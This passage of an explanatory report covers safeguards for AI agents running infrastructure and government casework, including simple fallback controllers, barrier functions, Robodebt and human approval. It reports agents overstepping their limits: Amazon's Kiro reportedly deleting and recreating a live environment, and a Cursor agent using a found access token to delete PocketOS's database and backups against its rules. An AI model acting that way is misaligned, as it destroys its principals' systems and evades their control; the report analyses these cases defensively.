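| Filling a water tank | The inlet valve stays open and the tank overflows | A simple controller keeps the level between fixed limits | A gauge and valve that work without the agent |
| Cooling a data centre | The cooling stays too low and servers overheat | Conventional on-site rules run the cooling | Rules that can start from the current settings |
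| Discharging a grid battery | The grid suddenly has too little power | The battery's own controller responds to the grid's frequency | Enough charge to last until other sources take over |
| Managing a hospital's power | Wards stay disconnected from a working supply | An automatic switch connects critical circuits to a generator | Fuel, and a generator that staff have tested recently |

A fallback can run out. A battery that delivers 50 MW and has 25 MWh left will last half an hour. The agent can also use up the fallback before anyone needs it, for instance by selling the battery's last charge when prices peak in the evening. A hard limit should reserve some of the charge for emergencies.

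### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC. The guidance, which creates no legal duties, says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false data.

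Safety here means physical safety, so an LLM can still draft maintenance schedules. But it can be hard to tell which scheduling decisions affect safety. Postponing work on a pump is a business decision if the pump feeds an ornamental fountain, but a safety decision if it feeds a building's sprinklers.

According to the section on oversight, operators can put an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, but if the AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies want operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend that a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

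They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back to the plant. An attacker who takes over an agent that reads only exported data can't use it to reach the valves.

Operators need to know what share of the AI's alarms are false. A model that checks 500 pumps every day and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones raises about 150 false alarms a month. If two pumps a month are about to fail, only about one alarm in 76 is real, and staff will probably start ignoring the alarms.

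As a fail-safe, the agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. Safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it. This only works if operators can still run the plant by hand, a skill they may lose if the AI runs it every day.

Some operators may acquire AI without looking for it. The agencies report that equipment vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict a grid's frequency. They advise operators to ask whether a device can run without the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over switching its AI features on and off.

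The guidance leaves each operator to work out its own thresholds. Control engineers have a method for this that is much older than LLMs.

### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

The method is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for systems containing software too complex to verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complex to prove correct, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter them, and then checks that they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

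Commands to equipment are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the states from which it can do so the recoverable region. With an AI agent in charge, the process would be:

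1. The agent proposes a command, such as opening a valve further.
2. A small conventional program works out which states the plant could reach before the next check.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the command goes through.
4. If any of them isn't, the simple controller takes over. It keeps control until the plant is well inside the region, because switching back and forth at the boundary could itself make the plant unstable.

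Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, describes the safety layer's purpose as restricting what the AI may do to situations in which the safety conditions hold, rather than making the AI verifiable. One practical advantage is that the safety case for a Simplex system doesn't depend on which model proposes the commands, whereas a new version of a payments model makes much of the old test record obsolete.

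For this design to be safe, Sha says engineers must verify three things: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the engineers have planned for. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around the first two. It runs the AI and the safety software on one chip but in isolated compartments, and only the safety compartment handles the sensors and motors. If the AI's answer arrives late, the safety software can use the simple controller's command instead. That matters for LLMs too, since their response times vary. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented faults that the AI would otherwise have caused.

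Maderbacher and colleagues warn that many designs assume the simple controller works, and that without a proof all the safety guarantees are lost. A proof can also be too cautious and leave out states from which the simple controller could recover, which makes that controller take over more often than necessary. Their system tries to prove that such states are safe while the plant is running, and adds them to the region if it succeeds.

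### When the takeover has to happen

A hypothetical water company lets an agent decide when to fill a tank, so that the pumps run when electricity is cheap. The tank overflows at 5.0 m. The level can rise by 0.05 m a minute, the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 m, and detecting a problem and closing the inlet valve takes six minutes.

The water can rise by 0.3 m in those six minutes, and the gauge may already be reading 0.1 m too low. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the gauge reads

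5.0 − (6 × 0.05) − 0.1 = 4.6 m.

In the worst case, the true level is then 4.7 m and reaches 5.0 m just as the valve closes. This leaves no safety margin, so a careful engineer would choose a lower figure.

If an operator has to approve the closure and may take ten minutes to answer, the response time rises to 16 minutes. By the same calculation, the takeover point drops to 4.1 m, and the company loses the use of another half metre of its tank. It makes more sense to let the controller close the valve by itself and have the operator decide when the agent may resume.

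Closing the valve must also be safe for the rest of the system. If the pumps keep running against a closed valve, they may overheat or burst a pipe, so the controller has to stop them too. If the tank supplies a hospital, it also needs a minimum level, with a similar calculation for how fast it can empty.

### Separate safety equipment

The simple controller can fail too. If the gauge sticks at 4.3 m, the controller will never take over, even if the company has proved its software correct. So the tank needs a second safeguard that doesn't use that gauge, for example a float switch at 4.8 m wired directly to a second valve. The water can rise from 4.8 m to 5.0 m in four minutes, so this valve has to close faster than that.

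To keep the float switch from tripping whenever the controller takes over late but successfully, the company has to lower the takeover point to 4.4 m, so that even a worst-case takeover stops the water at 4.8 m. Each extra layer of protection slightly narrows the range of water levels in which the agent can operate.

The second layer is worth much more if it is independent of the first, as with the payments agent's order and warehouse records. If the controller and the float switch both relied on a gauge that fails one time in 200 when it is needed, both would fail together at least that often.

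Canadian regulations require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to teams of AI agents in engineering, cites operating experience with digital controls in which the main concern was software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, so a second copy of the agent's model would make a poor safety system for the tank. The agent must also be unable to adjust or disable either safeguard.

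### Slowing down before the limit

Switching to another controller is abrupt. A gentler approach uses a control barrier function to restrict the agent more and more as the plant nears a limit. This is a function *h* of the plant's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For the tank, *h* could be 5.0 minus the water level.

The plant stays safe if every command satisfies

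rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. In other words, the plant may approach the limit, but it must do so more slowly the closer it gets. With α(*h*) = 0.1*h* per minute, the agent may raise the level by up to 0.05 m a minute at 4.5 m, by 0.02 m at 4.8 m and not at all at 5.0 m. The remaining gap can shrink by at most a tenth of its current size per minute, so it never falls below zero.

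If the agent asks for 0.05 m a minute at 4.8 m, the software replaces this with the nearest safe command, 0.02 m a minute. It leaves safe commands unchanged. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable α exists if any controller can keep the system within its safe limits, so the condition isn't needlessly strict.

This version assumes an exact gauge and a valve that responds instantly. To allow for the real tank's six-minute delay and sensor error, the company can use 4.6 minus the gauge reading as *h*. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a related kind of proof, called a barrier certificate, to calculate when a Simplex system should switch.

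Finding the right *h* is harder for fast-moving machines. An aircraft in a steep dive may be above its minimum altitude but unable to avoid going below it. The software in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, and checks that it would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the software blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre.

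They tested it on a modified F-16 fighter in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, location and acceleration every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Such a pilot is a good stand-in for a faulty agent, although no AI flew the aircraft in these tests. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics, which depends on a model of the aircraft.

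### When the model of the plant is wrong

Suppose the company adds a pump and nobody updates the safety software. The level can now rise by 0.08 m a minute. If the controller takes over at a reading of 4.6 m and the true level is 4.7 m, the tank overflows in less than four minutes, but the valve needs six. The takeover point should have been 4.42 m. A valve that has slowed with age would cause the same kind of error.

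Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or modelling errors push a system past its limit, the barrier condition drives it back. This is useful for a robot that has drifted slightly out of its lane, but it helps little after water has already flooded a street.

One remedy is to add a margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a version of the condition for systems that software checks at regular intervals:

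*h*(predicted next state) − *c* ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(current state),

where γ sets how much of the remaining gap the plant may use up in one step, and *c* covers the model's error. If the gap is 0.4 m and γ is 10%, the agent may raise the level by 0.04 m in the next minute without a margin, but only by 0.03 m with a *c* of 0.01 m. The true condition then holds as long as the model doesn't underestimate the rise by more than 0.01 m.

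Sensor errors need a separate allowance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) strengthens the barrier condition so that the system stays within the original limit when errors in the measured state are small. With larger errors, it stays within a wider limit. For the tank, the wider limit might be 5.1 m, but the wall ends at 5.0 m. The company would have to set the official limit low enough that the wider one is also below the rim. The stronger condition is guaranteed to be achievable wherever the ordinary one is, but only if there is no limit on the commands, and a real valve can't close faster than its motor allows.

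No margin covers every mistake, so the software should also compare its predictions with what happens. If the level rises by 0.08 m in a minute when the model predicts at most 0.05 m, even after allowing for noise in the gauge, the controller should take over at once instead of waiting for the level to reach 4.6 m. If the inlet valve has jammed open, taking over won't help, and the company needs the second valve.

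### Google's data-centre cooling

Google put many of these ideas into practice years before the current agents. In 2016, it began with a system that recommended cooling settings to its data centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the AI control the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

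Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions with low confidence and checked the rest against safety rules the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own rules before carrying it out. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time and let conventional rules run the cooling.

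Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% better nine months later. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in exchange. These are the company's own figures, and some of the improvement may come from other changes. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the operators or the automatic safeguards had to intervene, which would be better evidence about safety than the savings are.

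The design suited cooling, where checking every five minutes is reasonable. It would be far too slow for balancing a grid from second to second. The AI was a set of predictive models with one narrow job, rather than an LLM that reads emails. However, the system sent commands from the cloud into the plant, and CISA and its partners now advise operators to avoid that kind of inbound connection. An operator who copied the design today would rely heavily on the local checks.

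### The Kiro incident at Amazon

Servers and databases are infrastructure too, and software engineers often let agents change them directly. In mid-December 2025, a system used by Amazon Web Services customers went down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in The Standard. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

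Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second such outage. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

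The two accounts can be reconciled. The agent's permissions explain how it could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it. A company that gives an agent an employee's permissions can't rely on that hesitation. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible under either account.

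An agent can contribute to an outage by giving bad advice, even if it has no permissions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March, and links trouble on the site to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the hosting company Railway's side of the story:

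1. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it.
2. It found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project.
3. It sent a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface. On Railway's website, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used carried it out immediately.
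4. The command also removed the database's backups from view, so they seemed to be gone.

Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to every route and to backups.

The agent had instructions not to do this. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the agent afterwards quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rule didn't stop the deletion, and a token without permission to delete would have.

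### Permissions, backups and staged changes

An agent that works on test systems should have credentials that don't work on live ones. The company also has to search the agent's machine for other credentials, since PocketOS's agent used a token it had found on its own. Short-lived tokens help because an old one left in a file no longer works.

A company should keep a backup under an account that the agent can't reach, and practise restoring it. If the agent's credentials can delete both the database and its backups, the company effectively has one copy. The time between backups determines how much data the company can lose. If it backs up every night, a deletion late in the afternoon destroys most of a day's bookings, even if the restoration goes perfectly.

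Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices it before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the staff return on Monday. The system should therefore alert a person as soon as it schedules a deletion. For data that nobody uses every day, such as last year's tax records, the delay should be much longer.

Making changes in stages limits the damage from errors other than deletion. Railway lets users review a list of proposed changes before any take effect, and a company can then apply them to one server and watch it before changing the rest. For industrial AI, CISA and its partners similarly recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then to the working plant. The water company could run its agent on a simulated tank, then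 on one real tank for a month, and then on the others. The tests should include a simulated storm and a stuck gauge, because a quiet month may contain neither.

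## Letting agents take part in government decisions

Governments have announced much bigger roles for AI agents than they report agents having so far. In most official accounts from 2026, agents help staff or answer questions from the public, and officials still make the decisions. That caution is sensible, because a wrong decision can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the agency responsible may never learn of the mistake.

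### What governments have announced and what they use

The United Arab Emirates probably has the most ambitious national plan. In April 2026 its government promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". It will assess ministers partly on how quickly they do this, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

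The first four agents, which the government launched in May, have more modest jobs. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps to verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff, and one manages IT services and assists technicians. An assistant for the public, Mira, is due in March 2027.

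In November the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to at least halve the time government operations take. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) lists the strategy's targets, which don't include a maximum rate of wrongful decisions. A decree-law followed in December. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir) reports that the law bars AI from exercising an agency's discretionary powers but lets it analyse cases and recommend results. Agencies must also tell people if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences. The law is much more cautious than the April announcement, but officials whose superiors judge them on speed may accept AI's recommendations without much checking.

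Albania's Diella is better known but seems to do less. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. The avatar's first speech to parliament described Diella more modestly, as a helper for people rather than a replacement, according to Fortune (2025).

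There is no sign that Diella evaluates tenders yet. Rama said in a speech that work on the new electronic procurement system was only about to start, and that Diella was still being prepared for it (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella is meant to collect bidders' details from more than 40 public registers and to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reported that the economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. However, Abc News' *“Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* reported in October 2026 that use would begin that autumn.

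Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Even if the accusations prove false, a company that can't bribe an agent could still bribe the people who write the agent's evaluation criteria or maintain its records.

The United Kingdom is starting with enquiries from the public. Anthropic is helping to build an optional assistant for the GOV.UK website that guides people through government processes, beginning with employment. Futurescot reported that a pilot should begin in 2026. Later versions might carry out tasks, such as updating the address on someone's digital driving licence.

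The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is also testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The model isn't an agent, and the department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). But the choice of whom to review can be unfair even if every review is fair. Suppose two groups, each with 10,000 claimants, have errors in 5% of their claims, and the model selects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, at random within each group. Staff will find about 100 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. If the department trains the next model on those totals alone, that model may rate the first group as riskier and select even more of its members.

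### How Robodebt created debts that nobody owed

Two older systems show how far a mistake in public casework can spread. Both were conventional programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. The tax office knew each person's annual earnings, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

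In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above A$100 that fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. The software averages her earnings over the year and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.

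| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit she received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and still appears to owe A$5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings stay about the same, and many people who need benefits have irregular work.

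Comparing records with tax data was a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, but the department wrongly treated a discrepancy as proof. It could have asked employers for the fortnightly figures, as its staff had often done before. Instead it told people to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the software used the average and raised a debt. The automated scheme began sending up to 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year.

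The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government had to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet left this out. Tribunal members later ruled in individual cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept using averages for everyone else. The Commission also heard from the families of people who took their own lives after learning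 of alleged debts.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they hadn't worked.

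The state could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a claimant who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. It collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without staff involvement and found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. This error rate covers only the fully automated findings up to August 2015, not every fraud case in the state.

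A modern agent might have avoided some of these errors by reading a claimant's explanation that the work was seasonal, or by noticing that nobody had opened the questionnaire. But it could also have made a false debt more believable by writing a fluent, personal letter to justify it. And if its instructions had been to treat silence as an admission, a better model would only have followed them more consistently.

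### Why the agency may not notice

A wrongful refusal, unlike a misdirected payment, saves money for the organisation that made it. The person refused didn't choose to use the agent and can't switch to a competitor.

Appeals reveal only some of the errors. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them wrongly, and a tenth of the people wrongly refused appeal and win. The agency will see 50 successful appeals and may conclude that 99.5% of its refusals were right, when the true figure is 95%. The people who don't appeal are also likely to include those who most need help, because an appeal takes time, confidence, records and sometimes a lawyer.

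The state's authority makes this worse. People who receive an official letter about a debt tend to assume the government has checked its records. Some Australians paid debts they didn't owe because they couldn't show the figure was wrong and didn't suspect the department had guessed it. An agency can often deduct a debt from future benefits without going to court, so a judge may never examine the evidence.

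### Automating approvals but not refusals

An agency can let an agent approve clear claims and leave refusals to officials, but it has to define a refusal broadly. Awarding £300 a month to someone entitled to £400 is a partial refusal, and closing a claim because a document didn't arrive is also a refusal. An agent that keeps asking for one more document can refuse a claim without recording a decision. The software should pass a claim to an official if the agent proposes less than the claimant asked for, or if the claim has been open longer than a fixed period.

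The official also needs the power and the information to reach a different decision. If Robodebt had required staff to approve every debt but had given them only the averaged income, they would have taken longer to approve the same false debts.

If a person disputes a debt, the agency should stop collecting it until someone has settled the facts. Suppose the agency would recover a £1,200 debt at £60 a month, and the dispute takes six months. Pausing collection means the agency receives £360 later if the debt is real, but it saves the claimant from losing £360 that they may have needed for food if the debt is false. Some people will dispute real debts to gain time, but the agency can still collect those debts afterwards.

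### Notices that let people find the error

A notice should state the facts behind the decision, the rule the agency applied, and what the person can do about it. The woman in the example could have seen the mistake at once if her notice had said, "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight from July to December." A notice that says only "Our records show that you were overpaid A$5,850" gives the person almost nothing to check.

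Conventional software should fill in those facts from the record of the decision. A language model can put them into plain English or translate them, but it shouldn't supply the reason, because a model's account of why it did something may be wrong.

The agency also has to make sure the notice arrives. It can send a letter and a text message as well as using the online account, and have a person call if the decision would stop someone's income. If there is still no reply, the agency should record the answer as unknown, just as the payments software should distinguish an unknown delivery from a delivery of zero pallets.

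### Auditing decisions and reversing them together

Because appeals miss most errors, the agency needs to check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody has questioned. Reviewers should contact the claimant or the employer, since rereading the same file will usually lead to the same mistake. If they check 300 randomly chosen refusals and find no errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate for refusals below about 1%.

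Small groups need separate samples, as do invoices with new bank details. Self-employed people are an obvious group to sample, because irregular income led to errors in both Robodebt and MiDAS.

When an audit or an appeal does find an error, the agency should look for everyone else it affected:

1. For every decision, the software records the version of the model, the rule, the sources of the data and any assumption it made, such as an averaged income.
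2. After finding an error, staff search for all decisions that share the faulty element.
3. The agency pauses those decisions and any collection of money at once, before it has worked out which ones are wrong.
4. Staff or corrected software decide the cases again. The agency then pays what it owes without waiting for people to apply.

If Australia's department had worked this way, the first tribunal ruling against an averaged debt could have led it to pause collection of all such debts, which would have helped people who didn't know they could appeal.

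The agency should practise this before launch with an invented fault, because the search will fail if the software never recorded the assumption. Batch reversal needs a different rule for mistaken approvals. Reclaiming thousands of payments from people who answered honestly would create new debts, so it may be fairer to correct only future payments unless there is evidence of fraud.

### Delay, fraud and human error

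Sending every possible refusal to an official can cause long delays, which also harm people. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month. An agent approves 7,000 of them within a day and passes on the other 3,000, which take an official an hour each. If each official works 130 hours a month, the agency needs about 23 officials. With only 15, it can handle 1,950 of these claims a month, so the backlog grows by 1,050 a month. After six months, 6,300 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue then will wait more than three months.

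AI may also increase the number of claims. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 potential cases of AI causing surges in requests to government, across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than a year earlier, and attributed the rise largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the extra claims will come from people who were always entitled to help and can now manage the paperwork. Fees would quickly reduce the number of claims, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that such measures often make access less equal.

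An agency with too few officials could make a modest interim payment to anyone who has waited longer than a month. It would lose some of that money to people who turn out not to qualify. The cost of the delay would then fall on the agency, which could reduce it by hiring more officials, rather than on claimants, who can't shorten the queue.

Automatic approvals also attract fraud. Once criminals learn which answers lead to approval, they can submit the same false claim under thousands of names. Suppose each false claim costs £1,200 before anyone discovers it, and checking a claim takes an official an hour and costs £25. If checks catch every fraud, they save money when more than about 2.1% of claims are fraudulent. If only 1% are, checking all 7,000 claims approved each month would cost £175,000 and prevent £84,000 of losses.

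But an organised attack could push the rate from 1% to 20% in a week. The agency therefore needs the same safeguards as the payments agent: confirmation from records that the claimant can't write to, and a daily limit on payments to new bank accounts. Once the limit is reached, further claims should go to officials rather than be refused, because honest claimants are still entitled to payment.

Human officials make mistakes and can be prejudiced, tired or inconsistent. An agent that is right more often would spare some people a wrongful refusal, so a permanent ban on automatic refusals could do harm. But it also matters how errors are distributed. If 100 officials work independently, a claimant whom one of them treats badly has a fair chance of a better result from another. A fault in shared software affects everyone in the same position, and asking the same system to look again won't help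 them. However, if the software's decisions are well recorded, its errors can be much easier to find and reverse than those of 100 officials.

People designed Robodebt, ignored warnings about it and defended it for years, so it also doesn't show that people are safer than software. It is better evidence for independent audits and appeals than for having an official click "approve", especially since officials often defer to a computer's recommendation.

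An agency that thinks its agent could handle refusals should first run it in shadow mode on a random sample of claims. Officials would decide these claims as usual, and independent reviewers would then check them. The agency would need to compare the agent with the officials on wrongful refusals and waiting times as well as overall accuracy, separately for groups with unusual circumstances.

### What the law requires in the EU, the UK and the US

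In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A government can make an exception by law if that law includes suitable safeguards. An agency can't avoid the rule by having an official sign the result. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court ruled that people are also entitled to a meaningful explanation of how such a system used their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clearer when automated decisions are allowed.

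The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits. These systems must have effective human oversight, and public bodies that use them must assess the effects on people's rights. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until December 2027, the GDPR and each country's administrative law will therefore provide most of the protection. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also argue that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

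The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22. Since its main rules on this took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more situations. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The DWP's promise that staff will decide may therefore go further than the law requires, and a later government could drop it. Claimants would still have the right to ask for a reconsideration and then appeal, and the department would still have to comply with equality law.

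The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but the Constitution requires due process before the government takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed disability payments to stop before a full hearing, and told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. So an agent's error rate could become important evidence in court. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused could sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

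A White House memorandum of April 2025 set minimum practices for high-impact AI in federal agencies, including testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices or stop using any system that didn't meet them, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't apply to another system like MiDAS.

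## Human approval and the power to stop an agent

Most of the safeguards described so far hand a decision to a person. A clerk confirms new bank details, an official decides on refusals, and an operator takes over the plant. This helps only if that person can realistically disagree with the agent and the agent stops when told to. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, an overseer needs knowledge of what the system can do, a view of its actions, control over them, and time to intervene.

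### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action in advance, watch the agent and step in, or review its work later. The choice depends mainly on how fast the action takes effect and how long it remains reversible.

| Kind of oversight | When it can work | Use for the payments agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action can wait for an answer | New bank details | People start approving out of habit |
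| Live monitoring | Damage builds up over minutes or hours | A run of payments to one new account | A person is too slow to stop a single payment |
| Review afterwards | Someone can still undo the error, or the company can absorb it | A random sample of small payments | The loss has already happened |

Live monitoring is the easiest safeguard to overrate. ICAEW reports that PocketOS's founder was monitoring the agent that deleted his company's database, but the deletion took only nine seconds and he had no chance to intervene. The payments agent pays an invoice every 14 seconds, so a clerk watching it could notice a strange pattern but couldn't check each payment.

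People can also supervise an agent before it starts. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) restricted their agents in advance and planned work with them, as well as monitoring and reviewing that work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans, but those strategies did less to help people intervene once such an action was visible.

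### Forty cases a day

Suppose the payments agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and escalates 2% of them to a clerk. At six minutes each, these 40 cases take the clerk four hours. If two of the day's invoices are bad and the agent escalates 80% of bad invoices, the clerk sees an average of 1.6 bad invoices a day. Only 4% of the escalated cases are then bad, and the clerk reviews cases for an average of two and a half hours between one bad invoice and the next.

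A clerk who approves everything without reading it will finish quickly and be right 96% of the time. Nobody will notice until a supplier complains weeks later.

The share of bad invoices the company stops is the share the agent escalates multiplied by the share of those the clerk catches. Escalating more invoices raises the first share but can lower the second, as in this example with invented catch rates and a fixed four-hour shift.

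| Invoices escalated | Bad invoices included | Minutes per case | Share the clerk catches | Bad invoices stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
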